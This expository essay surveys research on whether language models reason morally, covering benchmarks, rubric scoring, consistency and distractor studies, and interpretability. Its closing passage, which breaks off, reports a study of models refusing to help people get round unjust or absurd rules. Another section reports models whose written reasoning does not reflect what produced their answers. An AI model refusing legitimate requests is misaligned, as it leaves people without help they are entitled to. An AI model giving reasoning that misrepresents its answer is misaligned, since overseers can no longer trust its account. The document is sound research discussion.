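- **Noticing what matters unprompted.** Rules run out, so the system has to see which features of a situation are relevant without someone listing them.
- **Weighing.** It compares considerations that conflict, and the result depends on how strong they are in this case.
- **Extending to new cases.** It can deal with situations that neither its designers nor its training examples covered.
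- **Seeing when a rule is defeated.** It can tell when following a rule would be a mistake, and when it should follow the rule despite its own view.
- **Revising principles.** It can find fault with the principles it started with. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers about new cases. He argued that a machine unable to question its initial instruction would need designers who had made no mistakes.
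- **Acting on the result.** Its conclusion affects what it does, which distinguishes reasoning from commentary.

None of these six marks requires consciousness, so Véliz would say that a system could have them all and still not be a moral agent, because it would not care about anyone. The marks distinguish reasoning from compliance, and a system could presumably reason well without caring.

A variation on the medication case shows how reasoning ethically differs from complying with rules. The robot brings a patient her heart tablet. She refuses it and says that yesterday's was white and this one is pink. The ward's rule is to accept a competent adult's refusal, record it and move on.

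A good nurse would check the label, because the pharmacy may have sent the wrong drug. If it has, the patient was right to refuse, and she needs the correct tablet. If the pharmacy has only changed its supplier, the nurse can explain this and offer the tablet again. If the patient still refuses, the nurse has to weigh the patient's right to refuse against the harm she risks. Afterwards, the nurse might conclude that the ward's rule is incomplete, and that staff should ask why a patient is refusing before recording the refusal.

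The table shows how four kinds of system compare with her.

| Mark | Lookup table | Constraint checker | Learned principle | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing unprompted | No | No | No, a person enters the scores | Yes, if the detail reaches it |
| Weighing | No | No | Yes, among three duties | Apparently |
| Extending to new cases | No | Only where its terms apply | Yes, within one dilemma | Apparently |
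| Seeing when a rule is defeated | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Revising principles | No | No | Only when people supply new cases | Within a conversation |
| Acting on the result | It reaches no result of its own | It blocks what its rule forbids | Yes, if it controls a robot | Unsettled |

A lookup table pairs each situation with a response. If its designers described situations by 30 yes-or-no facts, it would need 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion, and another ten facts would bring this to about 1.1 trillion. A robot using the table might correctly check the label when a patient refuses a tablet of the wrong colour, but only because the designers had noticed that the colour mattered. If the table had a correct row for every situation, it would have perfect moral performance, meaning that its outputs would always be appropriate, but no moral competence, which is producing such outputs because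 of what matters morally.

A constraint checker blocks any action that breaks a rule, such as giving a tablet to a competent adult who has refused it. It can handle some situations its designers didn't foresee, such as a robot trying to hide the tablet in jam. But it does not take account of why the patient refused. If she refused because the tablet was an unfamiliar colour, then changes her mind when a nurse explains that the pharmacy has a new supplier, the checker will still block the tablet unless somebody has written a rule for withdrawing a refusal.

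MedEthEx weighs the duties, even in cases it did not learn from, but it depends on its user to notice what matters. If the user assumes that the tablet is the right one, he may enter a serious risk of harm from missing it, and mark the refusal as less than fully autonomous because he thinks the patient is confused about the colour. The program will then advise him to try again, and he may persuade her to take the wrong drug. The program applies its principle correctly, but the scores he entered don't account for the possibility that the tablet is the wrong one.

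A language model that received the patient's exact words would probably mention the colour unprompted, since an unfamiliar tablet is a well-known sign of a mix-up. If a busy member of staff typed only "patient refused heart tablet", the model would not know about the colour, though it might ask why she had refused. Lazar observes that by the time someone has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words, they have already done almost all the work of moral perception. A robot on a ward would have to do that work itself after hearing a muffled remark and seeing a tablet in a paper cup.

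The model can also write that the ward's rule should give way here, and suggest a better one. The suggestion may not last, because the network's numerical values do not normally change while people use it. Unless someone saves the suggestion or trains the model on it, the next patient's conversation will start from the old rule. Even after writing all this, a model that controls the robot could still record the refusal and move on to the next bed.

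## How well language models analyse moral cases

Language models appear to weigh moral considerations and handle cases nobody prepared them for. How well they do this is partly an empirical question, and published results range from slightly better than a professional ethicist to surprisingly poor, largely because the researchers measured different things.

### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed a test of intelligence that a computer passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. Part of its appeal is that researchers can run it without first deciding which moral theory is true.

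But being indistinguishable from a person is a poor standard for moral behaviour. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, point out that a machine could fail a moral Turing test because its answers seemed better than a person's. A judge might recognise the machine, for example, because it was more patient than a person would be. A machine could also pass by sharing people's faults, such as making excuses for whatever the judge admitted to doing.

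Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative version. The judge says which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the person's. A machine can no longer fail by being too good. But passing means little if the person is a poor adviser, and the result now depends on the judge's own moral opinions. Neither version shows whether the machine reasons or only imitates reasoning.

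Delphi, which researchers in Seattle put online in 2021, was an early system that would answer almost any everyday moral question. They had trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of what is acceptable, many of them from crowd workers. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is okay, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. Users soon found wordings that produced absurd answers. By 2025, when the journal version of the study appeared, general-purpose language models could give similar verdicts without special training and give reasons for them.

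Aharoni and colleagues compared the reasons that people and GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave for moral judgments. They gave 68 students on an introductory philosophy course ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, ranging from holding a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked why each act was or was not wrong. Raters then picked the best of the students' explanations. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to explain the same ten acts briefly, and kept its first answer for each.

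In the first part of the experiment, 286 American adults compared the two explanations of each act without knowing that a machine had written one of them. The typical participant rated GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more pairs than they did the student. GPT-4 was also rated higher on trustworthiness, fairness and virtue, though by smaller margins, and there was no clear difference in compassion. Participants were then told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and tried to identify it. The typical participant chose correctly in about seven pairs out of ten. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, and it may have failed partly because its answers seemed better. About 70% of participants also said the explanations differed in word choice, and the same share said they differed in length.

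This is weaker evidence of moral skill than it sounds. Armed robbery is obviously wrong, so participants were mostly comparing how well each writer explained why, and the human writers were beginners. In the case of the man with the gun, GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and autonomy, while the student called the victim "hard-working", which nothing in the description supported. GPT-4's explanation is better, but the two writers agreed about the act.

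### The model and the newspaper ethicist

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues set up a harder comparison, between GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated advice from both on the same kind of dilemma and considered the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

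People's preference for an answer does not show that it is correct. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped visiting his mother, who has dementia, because she no longer knows who he is. One adviser tells him to go anyway, since an hour of kind company may still cheer her up, even if she thinks he is a stranger. The other sympathises with him, sets out the reasons for and against visiting, and suggests a monthly phone call. Many readers might find the second adviser more thoughtful, even if the first is right.

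Post-training rewards language models for answers that people rate highly, so a test based on ratings partly measures how well that training worked. Style may also affect the ratings. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that in moral Turing test studies, a model's sophisticated language may affect how intelligent people think it is.

Hiding who wrote the advice makes such comparisons fairer but less like ordinary use. People who consult a chatbot know that it is one, and knowing the source affects how much people trust the advice, according to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Still, the ratings are evidence that ordinary readers do not find a model's moral advice obviously worse than an expert's.

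### Marking answers against a rubric

Instead of asking readers which answers they prefer, researchers can have experts say in advance what a good answer would contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 dilemmas. In 58.6% of them a model advises a person, and in the rest it must decide what to do itself. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. Most criteria concern the reasoning rather than the verdict, because reasonable people could choose either option. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something essential to a good answer to −3 for a serious error.

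In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition has minutes to decide whether to continue to the summit. Turning back would jeopardise years of funding and lose data that might help doctors treat patients who are short of oxygen. But Alex, the team's most reliable climber, is mildly confused and slow to react, both early signs of altitude sickness.

The rubric for this case has 20 criteria, whose weights add up to 51 points, ignoring minus signs. An answer earns a criterion's weight by doing what it describes, or by avoiding it if the criterion is negative, and the answer's score is the share of the 51 points it earns. An answer might set out the dilemma and the values at stake, weigh the research against the risk to Alex, and recommend turning back because his condition could quickly become fatal. By a rough count, it would earn 27 points, or 53%. It would lose the other 24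 by leaving out such things as the researchers' reputations, the burden of caring for Alex if he got worse, and his friend Maya's wish to go on. Yet it might be exactly the answer the leader needs, so a score of 53% does not mean that an answer is half wrong.

The language model GPT-oss-120b marked the answers. Experts had also marked a sample of answers to 100 of the dilemmas. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with an expert scored 77 and agreement between two experts scored 75, so the model seems an adequate substitute for an expert marker. The score of 75 also means that experts fairly often disagreed about whether an answer had made a particular point.

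Across 14 models, final answers scored 72.3% on average, and individual models ranged from 63.4% to 77.6%. The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying 85.1% of the criteria, and worst at explaining how conflicting considerations affect one another, satisfying 64.9%. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones from the same developer, and a model's scores in mathematics and coding were poor predictors of its score here.

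Chiu and colleagues put more emphasis on a lower figure, the average score of 55.0% for the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For commercial models, however, the researchers usually had only a summary of this reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 36.1% for its reasoning and 74.3% for its answers. It seems more likely that the summaries omitted much of what the model had considered than that it reasoned badly and then answered well.

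Long answers have an advantage under this scoring because they can mention more. The researchers tried to correct for this by multiplying each model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by the average length of its answers in characters. The correction is too strong. On the Himalayan case, the ten-character answer "Turn back." would earn about 9 of the 51 points, or 18%. A model that averaged that score with answers of that length would get a corrected score of over 1,700%.

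The best evidence of what counts as a good score comes from a check on the rubrics, in which the researchers asked experts to write about 500 words of reasoning on each of 30 dilemmas. The pieces meant to be of high quality scored 53% to 55% on average, so it is hard to regard 72% as a poor result. The comparison does not show that models reason better than philosophers, because the models' answers were longer and covered many more cases.

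### When models write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates language models because the models and the philosophers were given different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer should include, whereas the models wrote an answer, and a sensible answer leaves some considerations out. Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics too, from essentially the same instructions. For 100 dilemmas, they then used GPT-oss-120b to check whether each human-written criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric. The table gives the results for three leading models and four small ones, alongside the score each model's ordinary answers received on the same dilemmas.

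| Model | Human criteria its rubric captured | Score of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The leading models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers, so a missing point does not show that the model was unable to identify it.

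The small models' results make the high capture rates less impressive. LLaMA 3.2 3B has only three billion adjustable values, tiny by current standards, yet its rubrics captured almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and LLaMA 3.1 8B's captured more than Gemini's. When the same small models answered the dilemmas, they scored roughly 10 to 18 points below the leading models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. Another explanation is that a rubric can score well by listing considerations without weighing them. A rubric about a patient who refuses her medication can include both her right to decide and the harm she risks without indicating which matters more.

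Some of the human criteria are also so general that a model could match them without having read the case. In the Himalayan rubric, general criteria such as stating the dilemma, weighing competing values and reaching a clear conclusion account for about 21 of the 51 points, or 41%. Comparing each model's rubric with the human rubric for a different dilemma could show how much this matters. If the models' rubrics still captured half of the human criteria, a score of 81% would mean much less.

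The judge also applied a different test for each column of the table. An answer had to meet a criterion to get credit, while a rubric only had to contain the same underlying point somewhere. Zhu and Lazar also checked all 500 public dilemmas with a numerical measure of text similarity, and found a close match for only 53.5% of the points in the human rubrics. They warn that this measure can miss two criteria that express the same concern differently, so 53.5% is probably too low. Still, the gap between 53.5% and 89.0% shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

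### What the models added

Zhu and Lazar also compared the human rubrics with those of 11 models on 100 dilemmas. They chose these dilemmas because the human rubrics seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. They counted 5,748 criteria found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the human one, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

One of these dilemmas concerns a music journalist who must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers noted that the other band members may be blameless and that someone else might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's response was the only one to mention that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias him and that he could consult his editor, and all four points seem worth making.

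In the researchers' labelling, 2,559 of the models' 5,748 extra criteria fall under practical wisdom or framing, which includes presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. These criteria have more to do with organising an answer well than with the facts of the case. If that category is excluded for both models and philosophers, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. Consequences made up 36% of the philosophers' unique criteria and 15% of the models'.

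The models' rubrics were often longer too, which gave them more chances to include something new. In a separate sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria for each dilemma and the philosophers about 23. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23 and still had 1.63 unique criteria for every one unique to the philosophers. The models seem to notice relevant things that the philosophers left out, though perhaps not twice as many.

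### Were the human criteria too specific?

In the last part of the study, Zhu and Lazar ask why the models' answers had scored only about 70%. They blame many of the human criteria, which were supposed to describe what most good answers would include. In one dilemma, a patient hesitates over medication that a therapist recommends. A human criterion required the answer to explain that not taking it would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward, which a good answer could easily omit. The rewritten criterion requires only that the answer cover the practical implications of declining the medication, including possible effects on later treatment.

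GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed a new version of each one it classed as too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. When GPT-oss-120b marked the same answers again, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The complaint about the original criteria is fair, but making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet. The five models the researchers examined separately scored between 52% and 59% on the original criteria and between 94% and 97% on the rewritten ones. Over the whole benchmark, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% on the rewritten criteria, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2%. Either small models analyse moral cases almost as well as the best ones, or the rewritten criteria no longer distinguish between them.

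Scoring the original benchmark's weak answers under the new criteria could help decide between these explanations. Its experts deliberately wrote weak and middling answers as well as good ones, and the original rubrics distinguished these from the good ones. If the weak answers also scored about 90% under the new criteria, the rewriting would have made the test too easy. If their scores stayed low, the original criteria had probably been unfair to the models.

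Language models also did much of the judging. GPT-5.4, which wrote rubrics and answers for the study, also matched human criteria with model ones, helped to identify the unique criteria and decided which human criteria were too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reviewer, was also one of the models tested. Zhu and Lazar partly addressed the risk of bias by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a third model, Kimi K2.5, check a sample of criteria for generality. All three rated the human criteria as less general than any model's, so GPT-5.4 was not merely favouring its own work.

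Three language models may still share a bias towards the way language models write. They unanimously rated only 23.8% of the human-written criteria in the sample as too specific, much less than the 44% that the researchers changed. Philosophers who did not know who wrote each criterion would be more independent judges.

These results support the claim that language models are good at raising considerations that might matter in a clearly described dilemma. They are weaker evidence that models give each consideration the right weight, because an answer can satisfy most of a rubric by mentioning the considerations and linking them to some conclusion. Zhu and Lazar think models can weigh considerations too, but accept that such a rubric cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

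A more direct test would vary how serious one consideration is and keep everything else the same. In the Himalayan case, Alex might have a slight headache in one version, be mildly confused in another, and be unable to stand in a third. A model that weighed the risk sensibly would recommend turning back more strongly as his condition got worse. A model that praised safety and science equally in all three versions might still score well on a rubric.

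### What 69 evaluations left out

Studies in this field often emphasise well-described cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested language models' ethical competence. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a standard answer, often one from crowd workers. Only 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the standard one.

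Snoswell and colleagues object that most complex moral questions have no agreed answer to serve as a standard. Combining many people's opinions does not solve this, because a majority can be inconsistent even if each of its members is not. Suppose three nurses discuss a patient who has refused treatment:

| | Is she competent? | Should staff respect every competent refusal? | Should staff accept her refusal? |
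|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse B | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse's view is coherent, but the majority's answers to the three questions contradict each other: the patient is competent, staff should respect every competent refusal, and staff should not accept her refusal. A test that took the majority's answer to each question as correct would give full marks to a model that contradicted itself.

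Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Consistency was the most studied of these criteria. It was assessed in 28 papers, and several of the results were discouraging.

They also think users should be able to steer a model towards their own moral outlook, within limits, because reasonable people differ. Only 13 papers tested this. *MoReBench* has since added 150 cases in which models had to reason according to a named theory. Their answers scored on average 77.4% for Kant's ethics, 76.0% for Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and 68.8% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to.

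Most seriously, the studies rarely tested whether models could find the morally relevant facts themselves, because researchers almost always pointed them out in advance. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers made a model find them in a raw stream of information, and only 5 used anything other than text. The Himalayan case has the same limitation, because its description identifies Alex's confusion as an early sign of altitude sickness and ends with the question of whether to turn back.

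Models also rarely had the chance to ask questions, and only 3 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. When a test requires an immediate verdict, a model cannot earn credit for asking, for example, why a patient refused her tablet.

Researchers have paid increasing attention to the reasons models give for their verdicts. Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, usually by having people rate it. None investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

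## Whether a model's stated moral reasons drive what it does

A language model may advise a nurse against hiding a tablet the patient has refused in the patient's porridge, and explain that the decision belongs to the patient. That reason can be correct even if the refusal did not affect the model's advice. Perhaps its training text contained many condemnations of hidden medication, and the model would have objected just as firmly if the patient had asked the nurse to hide the tablet.

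### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, Nature, 2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested models for moral performance, which is whether they produce appropriate outputs. It argues that researchers need to test for moral competence, which requires those outputs to depend on what matters morally. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" presume a capacity that nobody has tests for yet.

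The distinction matters because a test covers only some of the cases a model will handle. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant. If the model's good answers depend on relevant facts, such as who will die soonest without an organ, they should stay good when new cases look different. There is no reason to expect this if the answers depend on familiar wording. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

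Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for it. One is the facsimile problem. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that nobody can tell from a chatbot's ethical advice alone whether the chatbot reasoned its way to it or repeated something from its training data. That data includes the standard dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them. The researchers would therefore use new cases, designed to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear.

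In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son and daughter-in-law can have a baby by artificial insemination, and the son then brings up his own half-brother. The arrangement sounds a little like incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance might condemn it for a reason that does not apply.

Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose test questions whose details can be swapped, some morally relevant and some not. In the tablet case, researchers could vary the day and, separately, whether the patient understands what the tablet is for. Only the patient's understanding should affect the advice.

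They would also repeat each question in different words and formats, because such changes can alter a model's answer. UAB Reporter quotes their example of a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

The last obstacle is moral pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, while people all over the world use the same few models. Better test questions cannot remove this difficulty, and Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate tests for different cultures.

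All these tests still look only at outputs, which is how the facsimile problem arose, but they can still provide evidence of competence. Haas and colleagues define competence by what the outputs depend on, and changing one fact at a time is a normal way to find that out. A model could easily have copied a single good answer about the porridge, but it is much harder to copy the right answers to 50 unfamiliar versions of the case that differ in small but important ways. May doubts that any current system has moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

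### Changes that should make no difference

If mentioning the weather changes a model's verdict on a moral case, the reasons it gives cannot fully explain that verdict. Researchers have tested for this by adding irrelevant material to moral cases, and their results appear to conflict.

Lazar describes a 2025 study by his group that used only twelve cases in each part. Models and people wrote analyses of short cases, and judges chose the better of two without knowing who had written them. The judges liked the models' analyses at least as much as people's. When the cases contained a lot of irrelevant detail, however, the models did worse relative to people. Three of the six models were significantly worse than members of the public at picking out what mattered, though all six were about as good as people at linking reasons to a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

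The noisy cases were also new, while the earlier ones came from published collections that the models may have seen in training. Performance may therefore have fallen partly because the cases were unfamiliar, as one would expect from the facsimile problem. Lazar himself considers the set of cases too small and suspects that length and style often sway human judges.

Shaw, Hahn, Rasgaitis and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 pieces of text and images that carry a positive or negative mood but have no bearing on the moral question. Adding these could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, and the negative ones were particularly likely to produce immoral answers. The researchers liken this to situationism in psychology, which holds that people's behaviour depends more on their circumstances than on stable character.

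Irrelevant influences affect people too, but perhaps less than they affect language models. Lazar cites a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that reports amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decision-making.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a much larger study from Lazar's group, found a more favourable result. The researchers gave eight models 1,000 cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat history or other distractions, and asked again. The models often listed a different number of features, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise". He adds that the distractions badly disrupted the answers of a very small model, with half a billion adjustable values, so the test can detect at least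 a gross failure.

To compare the lists, the researchers converted each feature into a string of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. This measures only whether the model gives the same answer twice, so a model that overlooked the patient's refusal in both versions of a case would look perfectly stable despite the error. The measure might also miss the loss of one important feature from a long list.

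The results of the two 2026 studies are compatible, because listing what matters and reaching a verdict are different tasks. A model could list the patient's refusal and the risk to her health every time but give the risk more weight after reading something gloomy. According to Lazar, his group borrowed some of its distractions from Shaw and colleagues. If the same distractions can change a model's verdict without changing the reasons it lists, something other than those reasons is affecting the verdict.

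That would be important evidence that stated reasons do not fully determine what a model concludes. But the two studies used different cases, so this is still a hypothesis. Asking the same models for a list and a verdict on the same cases, with and without the distractions, would test it directly.

### Whether the explanation fits the choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons models gave with the choices they made. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models, three times each under three kinds of prompt. In one dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Other language models classified the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about approval and rules,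 and those at the highest about general principles such as human rights.

About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Only 10% were at stage 4, which centres on law and social order and accounts for about half of people's reasoning. Each model stayed at much the same stage whatever the dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training has taught models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces mature reasoning. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

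The high scores are weak evidence for ventriloquism. A system that learned ethics from books has no obvious need to pass through a child's stages, and a moral philosopher would probably also score higher than the average adult. Staying at one stage is not necessarily a fault either. A nurse who always reasons from patients' rights would get the same classification every time, even if she had good reasons for accepting one patient's refusal and challenging another's.

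The association between the models' stated reasons and their choices was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), so the two broadly agreed. Some models, though, gave high-stage reasons but made choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models trained specifically for reasoning.

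However, Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and the choice itself probably has no stage. Someone can refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, because theft is illegal, or because he thinks the chemist's rights deserve respect. These reasons belong to different stages, but they lead to the same choice. A model that appeals to a high principle and then declines to steal has therefore not necessarily contradicted itself.

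Even a perfect match would not show that the reason produced the choice, because a model could choose an answer first and then write whatever justification usually accompanies it. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments, including some on reasoning models from 2025, in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had led to its answer. Researchers can check for this by planting a cue, such as a remark about which answer an expert prefers, and seeing whether the model follows the cue without mentioning it.

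Researchers can also change a model's reasoning and see whether its verdict changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did something close to this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, using six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios. Some prompts made the model reason in four set steps, while others let it answer freely. Some prompts also required the model to use a single moral theory, such as Kant's. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the accepted ones.

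| | Free to use any theory | Held to one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| No set steps | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Reasoning in steps improved the answers by seven points, but only when the model could draw on several theories. This suggests that the written reasoning affected the answers, since a justification added afterwards should not improve them. The lower scores for models held to one theory are harder to interpret. A model that followed utilitarianism strictly, for example, should disagree with common opinion on some cases, and would score lower as a result.

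In a larger experiment with three models, Huang and colleagues found that the dominant theory changed between 55% and 58% of the time from one step to the next. Only about 17% of the answers kept to one theory throughout. The changes could mean that the model was using whatever argument was available, but they could equally reflect how sensible people think. A nurse might start with the patient's right to refuse treatment, then consider the harm the patient risks by refusing, and then ask what a kind person would do. Human annotators examined a sample of the changes and considered 94.4% of them logically justified.

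### Whether a reason still counts in the next case

If a model prefers one outcome to another because it relieves more pain, then increasing the amount of pain relieved should not make the model like that outcome less. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea in *Incoherent Values?* to challenge earlier claims that large models have coherent values.

The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome in order of desirability. One might run from a lonely patient getting a visit once a year, through once a month, to every day. When the models chose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

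The researchers then had each model compare every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes. For the ladder about visits, one such outcome might be a town getting a new library. Each model made each comparison 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half. The share of times it chose each rung gives a seven-point curve, which should never fall as the rungs improve if the model is coherent. If a model prefers daily visits to monthly ones, but chooses monthly visits over the library and the library over daily visits, its preferences are circular.

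With 100 ladders and 30 comparisons, each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that never fall. The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The table compares some of these scores with the percentage of curves on which the model's choices showed a statistically significant trend as the rungs improved.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
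|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, without reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Under this score, a curve fails if the model changes its choice just once in 20 trials at the wrong point, even if the curve otherwise rises steeply. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always picked the library, however often the patient had visitors, would get full marks for that comparison.

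This affects the ranking, because a high score can mean either that a model responds to a reason consistently or that it hardly responds to the reason at all. Opus 4.6 has the best score but the lowest percentage of curves with a clear trend, and Ajayi and colleagues remark on how flat its curves are. 42% of its curves showed no significant trend and only 19.9% failed, so at least 22% passed without showing a trend. Some flat curves are reasonable. If the alternative to the visits is saving a thousand lives, no number of visits should outweigh that.

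The low scores are harder to explain away. If a model recognises the better rung in 99% of direct choices, as GPT-5.4 does without reasoning, but produces a falling curve more than half the time, it is not applying one stable ranking, so its explanation of one choice would be a poor guide to its next.

Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were most coherent about outcomes involving life and species and least coherent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreement in their training text.

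The study did not test people, who would presumably produce some falling curves too. Lazar accepts that people are rarely coherent, but he thinks social pressure and institutions that hold them to account partly make up for this. His group is exploring whether AI systems could have something similar.

### Moral concepts inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network itself to find out what produces a verdict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this with 14 models, using a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each concern, such as care, the researchers recorded a network's internal activity as it read short scenarios about that concern, then subtracted its average activity for other scenarios. The difference is a pattern that represents the concern, or at least accompanies it. The patterns separated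 Reddit posts by moral concern in broadly the same way as labels assigned by people.

Finding such a pattern does not show that the model uses it. An outsider could work out patients' ages from the dates of birth in a hospital's pharmacy system, even if no one considers age when choosing a dose. Likewise, a model may represent the patient's refusal while its advice depends on something else. Huang and colleagues, who also located moral theories in particular layers of two networks, make the same point about their own method.

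*Tracing Moral Foundations* therefore also added the patterns to the network's activity while it was running, and the models' moral outputs shifted in predictable directions. This is good evidence that the patterns can influence what a model says, evidence that finding them alone could not provide.

Changing a model's answer by intervening on its moral reasons is not evidence that those reasons produced its ordinary answers. If a nurse changes her mind after someone repeatedly tells her to think of fairness, fairness can evidently influence her, but it may have played no part in her original decision. The effects of such interventions also vary between models. When Huang and colleagues altered the activity of two models during their reasoning, the link between keeping to one moral theory and getting the accepted answer became stronger in one model and vanished in the other.

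A more informative experiment would use two versions of the porridge case, one in which the patient has refused the tablet and another in which she has asked the nurse to hide it. Researchers could copy the model's internal activity that represents the refusal from the first case into the second. If the model then objected to hiding the tablet, and removing that activity from the first case stopped it from objecting there, its stated reason would probably be its real one.

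### Seeing the reason and refusing anyway

Lazar says that his group has worked mostly on the analytical part of competence. Of the group's work, *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) comes closest to the practical part, which is acting on the reasons. It examines requests for help getting around a rule, and the model's conduct in this case is whether it helps.

The researchers used a language model to generate 1,290 such requests. In some, the rule was fair and properly applied, so a good adviser would decline. In the rest, the rule came from a body with no right to impose it, was unjust or absurd, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception in that case. One user was a journalist trying to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. An automated check removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, and human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200.

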